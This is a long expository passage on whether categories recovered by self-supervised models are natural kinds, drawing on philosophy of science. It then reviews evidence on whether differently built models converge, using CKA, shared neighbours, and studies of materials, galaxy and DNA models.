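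Slater's own account requires only that the cluster be stable in a particular way. If five friends usually go out together, someone who sees three of them can expect the other two to be nearby. A cluster of properties has this "cliquish stability" if many smaller sets of the properties each make the whole cluster likely, and would still do so if circumstances were different. In a slightly simplified form, the condition for a kind $\varphi$ is

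$$p\;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\;\big[(\varphi_1x\Rightarrow\varphi x)\wedge(\varphi_2x\Rightarrow\varphi x)\wedge\dots\big]$$

Here $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are smaller sets of the kind's properties, $x$ is any object, and $\Rightarrow$ means "makes likely". The symbol after $p$ means that the statement in brackets would still be true if $p$ were. The condition must hold for every relevant supposition $p$ compatible with the laws of nature. Which suppositions are relevant depends on the field. A doctor needs to know whether a patient would have responded differently to an earlier injection, but not what would have happened if humans had evolved differently.

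Masked prediction comes close to testing the statement in brackets, because the model has to estimate some properties from the others, so recovering a category is more direct evidence that it is a kind in Slater's sense than in Boyd's. But held-out examples from the same collection show only that the properties go together under the conditions in which people collected the data. Testing on data from new laboratories, donors or telescopes covers a few more of the suppositions. Good prediction also doesn't require separate groups, since height helps to predict weight even though people don't come in distinct sizes.

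Scientists may want more from a kind than stability. Lemeire argues in *The causal structure of natural kinds* that clusters can explain why we can generalise from some members of a kind to others, but only partly explain why kinds are so useful in science.

### Many classifications of the same things

John Dupré's promiscuous realism holds that the same things can be classified in many ways, which cut across one another and can be equally real. An ecologist might group wolves with eagles as predators, while an evolutionary biologist would group wolves with deer as mammals. Dupré (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, accepts that evolution, ecology and body form are connected, but sees no good reason to expect them to divide organisms into identical groups.

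If he is right, different training tasks should recover different classifications, each useful for some purpose. The galaxy results fit this, since images and stellar motions divide early-type galaxies differently. The disagreements between SCOP and CATH fit it less well, because some of them are about whether two protein domains share an ancestor, a question with only one correct answer.

On Dupré's view, a model's failure to recover a category is little evidence that the category isn't real, because the model may have found another real classification instead. This makes his view hard to test with one model. A better test would be to train separate models on different measurements of the same organisms. In *Promiscuous Realism*, the essay Dupré was replying to, Wilson defends an "integrative" conception of species as an alternative to Dupré's pluralism. If models of DNA, anatomy and behaviour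 all recovered the same species, Wilson's position would become more plausible.

### Categories that suit many inquirers

A fourth group of accounts makes natural kinds depend partly on people's interests. *The Use of Natural Kinds in Evolutionary Developmental Biology* (2013), for example, argues that scientists should let the question at hand determine which kinds are natural. On the simplest version, natural kinds are whatever categories best serve our aims. Franklin-Hall objects in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* that three ceiling fans and a particular geranium would then form a natural kind if our only aim were to pick out those four objects.

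Counting only scientific aims avoids this result, but natural kinds would still change with scientists' priorities. Tooth wear can depend on where an animal lives, so some animals' teeth may be worn more like those of a neighbouring species than those of their own. If biologists studied only tooth wear, their natural kinds might not be species.

Franklin-Hall proposes that natural kinds are "categorical bottlenecks", or categories that serve both us and most "neighbouring agents". These agents are inquirers whose scientific aims and abilities differ somewhat from ours. Such categories can exist because properties cluster, so inquirers who care about different properties often arrive at the same groups. They can also exist because some things have a role in many different systems. Neurons, for instance, help explain so many kinds of behaviour that inquirers with quite different questions would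 all need the category.

The account is about inquirers, but we could extend it by treating a self-supervised model as a stand-in for a neighbouring agent. If the model recovered a category, that would suggest the category is useful for one more set of aims and abilities. However, the model would be a very close neighbour, since people chose its data and training task. Training a hundred models on the same data would hardly widen the range of aims and abilities. Researchers would also need to show that the category is useful to the model, for example by removing it from the model's internal state and checking whether predictions get worse.

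Franklin-Hall also raises a problem for people who think natural kinds are completely independent of us. Scientists' priorities influence their categories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those categories matched such kinds. To confirm a match, we would need separate access to natural kinds, through a method we had independent reason to trust. A model trained without labels is only partly independent, because scientists' priorities also influence which data it receives and which differences its training ignores. These recoveries may seem so significant because such a model can look like the separate access we need.

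### Species

Biologists know a lot about why members of a species resemble one another. Boyd's list of mechanisms includes gene exchange within populations, barriers to breeding with other populations and shared pressures from natural selection. Common descent also explains why relatives have similar DNA. So when Evo 2's embeddings follow ancestry, they are evidence of a cluster with a known mechanism.

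However, common descent produces similarities at every level of the tree of life, so it doesn't single out species. Slater discusses two fruit fly species, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, that look almost identical but are reproductively isolated. Boyd was willing to count their whole genus as a natural kind, but interbreeding can't hold such a kind together. Slater argues that the two species remain alike largely because they inherited the same properties and nothing has since disrupted them, so their similarity is stable without a homeostatic mechanism. It is also unclear whether a gap separates bacterial species.

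Clusters of shared properties may not match the branches of a tree of descent either. In *Homeostasis, Higher Taxa, and Monophyly*, Boyd acknowledges that the cluster of properties that defines a larger group need not have appeared when a single species split in two. He revises the definition of a group with a common ancestor in response. A model that groups organisms by shared properties could therefore divide them differently from a tree of descent, even if both are accurate.

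Species can also contain lasting differences between their members. Ereshefsky and Matthen (2005), in *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History*, argue that Boyd's account can't explain these differences adequately because it focuses on similarities between individuals. A model trained on photographs might put peacocks and peahens in different clusters, which would accurately reflect their appearance, while a model trained on DNA would be more likely to keep them together. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* tries to rescue Boyd's account by using information theory to define what it means for properties to occur together.

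Some philosophers and biologists deny that species are kinds. Michael Ghiselin and David Hull argued that a species is an individual, a single historical thing of which organisms are parts. If they are right, a model that recovers species has learned to identify which of these historical individuals a genome comes from, much as someone might recognise members of a family. This would still be a real discovery about the world, but not of a natural kind.

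### Cell types

Descent is much less useful for classifying cells, since closely related cells can become different types. Slater (2013), in *Cell Types as Natural Kinds*, notes that biologists could legitimately classify cells by their developmental history, structure, function or location, among other things. A single-cell model receives only gene activity data, so a match with one classification doesn't show that the others are less natural.

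A plausible mechanism for Boyd's account is a set of genes that keep one another active after the signal that first switched them on has gone. But the philosopher Carl Craver has pointed out that defining kinds by their mechanisms requires a way to tell when two mechanisms are of the same kind. The liver cells in two people, for example, are kept in their type by separate mechanisms, so the cells belong to one kind only if those mechanisms do. Appealing to a further mechanism raises the same question again. Slater's account avoids this problem because it requires only that the cells' properties form a stable cluster.

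Slater suggests that the properties of some cell types may form a stable cluster in the body but not in a Petri dish. Researchers could test this by training a model on tissue samples and using it to predict hidden genes in cells of the same type grown in a dish. If the predictions became much worse, and differences in equipment could not explain the drop, the type might be a natural kind only relative to the body. The result would also help distinguish lasting cell types from temporary states.

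Usefulness may be part of what biologists mean by a cell type. Lubiana and Nakaya, in *Towards a pragmatic definition of cell type*, find no consensus on a definition and propose that a cell type must be explicitly defined, identifiable within a group of organisms and theoretically useful. If a model recovers a cell type, that is evidence that the type is identifiable, but whether the type is useful depends on what biologists can do with it.

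### When a model finds a continuum

Suppose cells are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1, and two independent measurements each give a cell's position with an error equally likely to be anywhere between -0.1 and 0.1. If biologists divide the scale at 0.5 and call the halves type A and type B, the two measurements will agree on the type of 93% of cells. Dividing the scale at 0.4 would also give 93%, so the data support the scale but don't favour either boundary. The types could still seem to pass Slater's test, because one measurement predicts the other well.

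If there were a real gap, one boundary would give higher agreement than the others. For example, if there were no cells between 0.4 and 0.6, a boundary at 0.5 would give 100% agreement and a boundary at 0.4 about 96%.

Franklin-Hall compares categories like the ungapped types to constellations. We could have divided the night sky differently and navigated just as well. Other inquirers would find the same stars but have no reason to prefer our divisions. Similarly, neighbouring agents might all discover the scale but divide it in different places.

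A model that finds a smooth range where textbooks list separate types, as with mouse calls, may have found something real while giving evidence that the boundaries are conventional. Such a result partly supports the natural abstractions hypothesis, since temperature, the standard example of a natural latent, is also continuous. But the result counts against the further claim that the categories people already use are mostly natural.

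A boundary can also appear in some measurements but not others. Temperature varies continuously, but water freezes at 0 °C, and a model trained only on thermometer readings would have no evidence of this. Before concluding that a boundary is conventional, researchers should check whether anything else changes there, such as how a cell functions or how an animal responds to a call.

### A batch as a counterexample

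A model can find a category without being told about it even if the category isn't natural. Batch effects are an example. Suppose a laboratory processes a thousand blood samples on the same day. The reagents, the equipment and the time the samples spent waiting affect the measured activity of many genes. These effects form a cluster, and the shared procedure is a causal mechanism that produces it. A self-supervised model may well find such a batch, as Geneformer seems to have done with the pancreas data, but biologists wouldn't include it in a taxonomy of cells.

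Slater doesn't require a kind's properties to occur in all circumstances, only that some of them reliably indicate the rest. The cluster can therefore be stable even if it would not have formed with different laboratory equipment. Requiring it to form with any equipment would rule out too many kinds. The effects of a popular sequencing kit could meet Slater's condition in hundreds of laboratories.

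A better reply is that the batch is a kind of record, not a kind of cell. The model grouped the records correctly, but it would be a mistake to assume that records in the same group come from similar cells. This reply works for faults in a sequencing machine or a telescope, though some procedures change the cells themselves. For example, the enzymes that separate cells from tissue can switch on stress genes. The fact that people caused this change doesn't rule out a natural kind, because synthetic chemical elements are as good candidates for natural kinds as any other elements.

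The remaining replies appeal to interests. Slater could accept the batch as a kind for quality control but not for cell biology, and Dupré could treat it as one more real classification. The batch is probably what Franklin-Hall calls a neutral kind, which serves some inquirers but does not serve both us and most of our neighbours. These replies are reasonable, but they imply that recovering a category is not enough to show that it is natural for the purposes of a particular science, because someone must also say what those purposes are.

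Researchers can make that judgement before they see the results by stating the changes under which a category must still hold. Biologists want to make predictions about cells that other laboratories will study, so a cell type should still hold when the laboratory changes. Researchers can build this requirement into the data by pairing records of one cell type from different laboratories, as in the earlier pairing of images from different telescopes.

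## Whether differently built models agree

Researchers can also look for structure in the world without using human categories. They give the same objects to two models and measure representational similarity, which is how similarly the models arrange those objects. The score uses no reference classification, so it can't depend on the choice between SCOP and CATH or on labels from an earlier clustering program. The comparison also directly tests one claim of the natural abstractions hypothesis, that ordinary learners come to represent the same variables.

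Agreement between two models is stronger evidence that they have recovered a natural category when the models are less alike. Similar models may agree only because they share something, such as their training data.

### Local and global measures

The simplest measure counts shared nearest neighbours. For each object $i$, a program lists the $k$ nearest other objects in each model and works out what fraction of the two lists overlaps. The average over all $n$ objects is

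$$O_k=\frac{s_1+s_2+\dots+s_n}{nk}$$

where $s_i$ is the number of objects that appear on both of object $i$'s lists. This is a local measure, because it ignores everything beyond each object's immediate surroundings.

A common global measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses all the objects at once:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\|X^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F}$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are tables with one row per object and one column per number in the embedding, with each column's average subtracted. The symbol $\|\cdot\|_F$ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and rotating an embedding space or multiplying all its distances by the same number does not change it. When each embedding is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' values.

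Suppose three models each place the objects A, B and C on a line:

| Model | A | B | C | Nearest neighbour of A, B, C | Neighbours shared with first model | CKA with first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 3 | B, A, B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 100 | B, A, B | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Third | 0 | 2 | 3 | B, C, B | 0.67 | 0.86 |

In the second model, C is much further away, but the nearest neighbours stay the same. In the third, B is closer to C than to A, which changes one of the three nearest neighbours. CKA falls by almost the same amount in both cases.

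Both measures need a correction for chance. With three objects and $k=1$, a random list matches half the time, so 0.67 is less impressive than it looks. The chance level for shared neighbours is $k/(n-1)$, which is tiny for large collections. The chance level for CKA can be much higher. If two models gave every object $d$ unrelated random numbers, their CKA would be about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 objects, that is 0.5 for 1,000 dimensions and 0.8 for 4,000. Real embeddings usually vary in fewer directions than this, so the inflation is smaller, but wider models can still score higher than narrow ones even when they agree no more closely.

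### The Platonic representation hypothesis and its revision

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that large enough models recover the reality that produces them. The team suggest three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions.

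Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks shared more neighbours with one another than weaker models did. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures. But the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, which means that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours counted for each object. With about 1,000 objects, chance would give 0.1. They leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

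They also offer a mathematical argument. Consider a contrastive learner trained to tell observations made close together in time from randomly paired ones. In an idealised world, the similarity of its embeddings for observations $a$ and $b$ approaches, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

which measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and each of these identifies the event, then pictures and sentences have the same pattern of co-occurrence. Learners trained on either will therefore reach the same similarities. Real observations lose information, so the argument doesn't strictly apply to them. A photograph can't show a belief in free speech, and a short caption leaves out most of a picture. When the team used more detailed captions, agreement between language and vision models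 increased, as the argument would suggest.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked how much of the reported convergence came from how similarity was measured. Both the width and the depth of the models can inflate the scores. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304, so the best match between deeper models is more likely to be high by chance, as in the earlier example of choosing the best of many analyses.

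The correction repeatedly shuffles one model's embeddings among the objects, which destroys any real correspondence, and recalculates the agreement score each time. A score counts as evidence of agreement only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. When researchers report the highest score across many layers, the correction also takes the highest score across those layers in every shuffle.

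After this correction, the trend towards greater agreement largely disappeared for global measures but remained for shared neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) lists CKA among the measures for which the trend disappeared. Local distances didn't converge either. Gröger's team therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models come to agree on which objects are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

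Global convergence is still an open question. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that applying the correction to a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend in CKA. They also point out that the original evidence for the Platonic hypothesis came mainly from shared neighbours, although the hypothesis claims much fuller agreement.

The weaker hypothesis may be enough for scientific categories. A species or a protein family could be recognisable from its members' neighbours even if two models disagree about how far apart these groups are. But agreement about neighbours doesn't show that a category exists, because objects spread evenly along a line also have neighbours.

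### Molecules, materials and proteins

The largest comparison of scientific models is *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It lists 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, but that total includes a random baseline and counts three language models three times each, with different prompts. Some models take a molecule as input in the form of a string of letters, and others take the positions of its atoms in space. The main measure was a version of CKA that counts only pairs of objects that are neighbours in both models.

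Models that predicted a material's energy more accurately had embeddings more similar to those of the most accurate model, UMA Medium. The inflation described above is probably minor here, because the team generally used 50,000 structures per dataset and took embeddings from one fixed layer. This left little room for width or a search through layers to raise the scores.

A more serious problem is that more than half of the listed models were also trained to predict energy, using energies and forces from quantum-mechanical calculations, so they are not self-supervised. Networks that make nearly the same predictions from the same inputs might well develop similar embeddings. The test materials also came from OMat24, a collection used to train UMA and several other models. Training on OMat24 would make a model both more accurate on the test and more like UMA, even if the models were not converging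 on a general representation of matter. The trend also appeared among models of one design as their size and accuracy increased, which is harder to explain this way, but those models shared an architecture.

On small molecules, MACE-OFF predicted energies well but had little in common with the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that it had settled on a solution that works only locally, citing its weaker results on a more varied benchmark. That may be right, but its training data could also explain the difference, since it was one of the few models of atomic positions trained mainly on small molecules, while most of the others were trained on materials. Treating every accurate model that disagrees with the majority as a local solution would also make the claim of convergence impossible to disprove.

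Protein models that take amino-acid sequences as input and those that take three-dimensional structures were almost twice as similar as the best comparable pairs of small-molecule models. This fits the earlier evidence that sequence models store information about which amino acids touch. But the two groups are not fully separate. ESM3 and ProstT5 are in both, once with each kind of input, and two of the other structure models, ProteinMPNN and ESM-IF1, were trained to predict a protein's sequence from its structure. Every model in the comparison therefore had sequence as either its input or its target.

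The study also found that, on familiar materials, models trained on the same dataset resembled one another more than models with the same architecture but different datasets did. For example, an eSEN model trained on OMat24 was closer to an EqV2 model trained on OMat24 than to an eSEN model trained on another dataset. If the structure of matter were the main influence, the choice of dataset should have mattered less.

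On unfamiliar inputs the pattern reversed. Edamadaka's team tested the models on large molecules unlike most of their training data and measured what they call information imbalance:

$$\Delta(f\to g)\approx\frac{2}{n}\times\text{average rank in }g\text{ of each object's nearest neighbour in }f$$

This is close to 0 if the nearest neighbours in model $f$ are also the nearest in $g$, and about 1 if $f$ gives no information about $g$. Unlike most similarity measures, it can differ between the two directions, which shows when one model contains information that the other lacks. For the unfamiliar molecules, it was low in both directions for most pairs, so the models agreed with one another, but they predicted energies badly and grouped by architecture instead of training data. The team attributes this to nearly all of them having collapsed onto embeddings that leave out important chemical information.

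Agreement between models can increase when they fail. Similarly, if several thermometers are all stuck at 20 °C, their readings match, so comparing them would not reveal the fault.

### The same galaxies through different telescopes

Astronomers can observe the same object with different instruments, so they can check whether models still agree when the sensor changes. They also have independent estimates of physical properties such as a galaxy's mass and redshift.

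In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) compared eleven families of models, nine of which had learned mainly from everyday images or text. They gave the models images from ground-based telescopes and the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), and compared some of the results with another model's embeddings of spectra. The revised version uses the shuffling correction.

Models whose linear probes predicted galaxy mass, star formation and redshift more accurately also shared more neighbours with other models and across instruments. CKA showed no such trend in nearly every test. The comparison of images with spectra, which record brightness by wavelength, is the most interesting. The two have almost no low-level features in common, so similar pixels can't explain why the same galaxies were neighbours in both.

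Model size predicted agreement less reliably than accuracy did. Larger models agreed more, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts, in 60 of 96 comparisons (62%). In the DINOv3 family, larger models agreed less in 18 of 27 comparisons. Borrell and colleagues excluded this family from most of the later tests because it behaved significantly differently from the others. They disclose the exclusion, but leaving out the family that fits worst makes the remaining trends look more general than they are.

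Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, followed this with a test of 36 models. They paired galaxy images from the Subaru telescope in Hawaii with images from three other surveys, and with spectra. In all 139 comparisons, at least one layer showed more shared neighbours than chance would produce, even after correcting for the search through layers. The same network processed both sets of images in the image comparisons, so these show that a network arranges galaxies similarly when the telescope changes, but not that separately trained networks agree. Only the 36 comparisons with spectra paired one model with another.

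Larger models did not agree more once the team accounted for the width of their embeddings, the survey and the model family. This is compatible with the trend in the earlier study, which linked agreement mainly to accuracy. In that study, accuracy still predicted agreement between instruments after the researchers accounted for size.

It is less clear what the shared neighbourhoods represent. Removing everything that brightness, colour and redshift could explain linearly left 97% of the local agreement. Some of the remainder may come from orientation on the sky and companions in the frame, which two images of the same galaxy tend to share. Training on everyday photographs is unlikely to teach a network to ignore these. Randomly rotating one set of images would show how much of the agreement depends on orientation.

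### Why a predictor can fail when neighbourhoods match

For 31 of the models, Duraphe and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict redshift from the Subaru images and applied it unchanged to JWST images of the same galaxies, then did the same in the other direction. They scored the probes with

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{sum of squared errors}}{\text{sum of squared errors when always guessing the average}}$$

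Within one survey, the probes explained about half the variation in redshift (mean $R^2$ = 0.503). Every transfer between surveys had a negative $R^2$. At the median of −1.43, the probe's squared error was 2.43 times that of always guessing the average redshift. Yet in all 31 models, the two sets of embeddings shared significantly more neighbours than expected by chance.

A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a network describes each galaxy with two independent numbers, $x$ and $y$, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that $x$ is the redshift in suitable units. For the first telescope the embedding is $(x, y)$, and a probe trained to predict redshift uses the first number. For the second telescope the embedding is rotated by a quarter-turn to $(-y, x)$, so redshift is now the second number. The rotation preserves all distances, so every galaxy keeps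 the same neighbours and CKA is 1. But the probe still uses the first number, which is now $-y$, and its $R^2$ falls from 1 to −1.

The probe can also fail without a turn in the arrangement. If the second telescope adds 1.5 to the first number in every galaxy's embedding, all the distances again stay the same, but each prediction is 1.5 too high and $R^2$ is −1.25. Such a shift is the simplest kind of batch effect, and it is perhaps a more likely cause than a turn because the same network processed both surveys. Another possibility is that the three colour channels of an image contain visible and near-infrared light in one survey but only infrared in the other, so the same apparent colour can go with a different redshift. Subtracting each survey's average embedding before applying the probe would help to tell these explanations apart.

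The models may therefore still share a concept of redshift, but the failed transfers show that any such concept needs translating between them. The theorem about natural latents guarantees only that a translation exists, and the test allowed none because it required one fixed linear formula to work on both surveys. For images and spectra, Duraphe's team did fit a translation, a linear map of both embeddings into a common space. It was statistically useful but weak. Its score for finding a galaxy's spectrum from its image, or the reverse, was the same as if the right match always ranked about 26th among roughly 4,000.

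Agreement between models also did not identify the most useful layer. The team chose one layer by how well it matched galaxies across surveys and another by how well it predicted a physical property. The layer chosen by matching gave worse predictions in all eight tests. On this evidence, agreement between models would be a poor substitute for the taxonomic labels that helped Goodfire choose its layer of Evo 2, though it might seem fairer because it needs no labels.

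### Two DNA models

*Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome* (Wu, 2026) compares Evo 2 with GenomeOcean, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on DNA from environments such as oceans, lakes and soils. Evo 2 processes DNA one letter at a time, while GenomeOcean processes common strings of letters as units. GenomeOcean is a transformer, whereas Evo 2 relies largely on another kind of network. Evo 2's training data came mostly from reference genomes but also included some environmental DNA.

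Wu fitted linear maps between the embeddings of two models, GenomeOcean and Evo 2, on 80% of a set of sequences and tested them on the rest. For bacteria and archaea, the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual embeddings was 0.997 when predicting Evo 2 embeddings from GenomeOcean's and 0.922 in the other direction.

The higher figure is less impressive because Evo 2's embeddings cluster around a single direction, and four principal components capture 95% of their variation. If every embedding had a cosine of 0.99 with the average, a map that returned the average for every input would score 0.99. Wu found that even a GenomeOcean with random weights could be mapped onto Evo 2 with high scores within a dataset. That map failed on other kinds of DNA, whereas one fitted to the trained GenomeOcean on human sequences still scored 0.989 on bacteria and archaea.

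Predicting GenomeOcean's embeddings from Evo 2's gives better evidence of agreement, because Evo 2's embeddings predicted those of a randomly initialized GenomeOcean poorly. Subtracting the average embedding before computing the cosine similarity would show more clearly how much the trained models have in common.

Something as simple as letter composition could account for much of the agreement between the two models. On DNA fragments from ten species, clusters based on counts of four-letter strings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.79, compared with 0.86 for GenomeOcean and 0.31 for its random version. Predicting both models' embeddings from string counts alone would show how much of the agreement letter composition explains.

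Wu also compared the models' ability to complete genes. Each model proposed 500 genes, and Wu gave both models the first 300 letters of every gene. Both models completed 153 of the genes proposed by GenomeOcean and 67 of those proposed by Evo 2. These overlaps are hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. For example, two models that each completed 55% of 500 genes would both complete about 150 of them by chance.

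### Agreement from common inputs

Most of these models were trained on similar data. Nearly all the protein sequence models in Edamadaka's comparison used UniRef50, a database that groups similar sequences and keeps one representative of each group. Most of the materials models learned from calculations that use the same family of approximations. If those approximations are wrong for a class of material, many models will agree because they have learned the same error. Developers also tend to choose similar architectures, training tasks and data-cleaning steps. Huh's team acknowledge that AI researchers often aim for systems that resemble human reasoning, which may cause some of the convergence.

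DINOv3 is a direct example of models agreeing with a common source. Its developers trained the smaller versions, called students, to imitate a single large teacher model. In Borrell's tests, larger students generally converged on the teacher, resembling it more and unrelated models less, while predicting galaxy properties at least as well as smaller students did.

Models in a comparison are also tested on the same objects. Two nearly identical photographs will probably be neighbours in any network, even one with random weights. The shuffling correction doesn't remove this agreement, because it measures similarity relative to no relationship at all. A stricter baseline would be the similarity between two untrained networks given the same inputs.

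Some of the evidence on whether differently built models agree comes from stitching. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small fitted layer, then check whether the combined network still works. Huh's team cite two such studies of image networks, one by Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi and one by Yamini Bansal and colleagues.

| What differed | Models compared | Result |
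|---|---|---|
| Data source | Image networks trained on objects or on scenes | The stitched network still performed well |
| Objective | Image networks trained with and without labels | Closely compatible when stitched |
| Data source or architecture | Materials models | On familiar inputs, a shared dataset mattered more than a shared architecture |
| Telescope | One image network given two surveys | Shared neighbours, but no transfer of redshift predictors |
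| Sensor, data and model | Galaxy images and spectra | Shared neighbours, more so for models that predicted physical properties better |
| Letter units, architecture and much of the data | GenomeOcean and Evo 2 | A linear map connects them, with the reservations above |

Models with different objectives and architectures still agree fairly well, but changing the data source has mixed effects. Networks trained on photographs of objects and of scenes may agree because both kinds of photograph share the same edges, textures and surfaces. The materials datasets, by contrast, differ both in which structures they contain and in how researchers calculated the energies.

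The comparison of galaxy images with spectra changes the most factors at once and leaves the least room for shared inputs. But astronomers used earlier images to select the galaxies for these spectra, in a few classes defined largely by brightness and colour. This selection can create groups that appear in both the images and the spectra.
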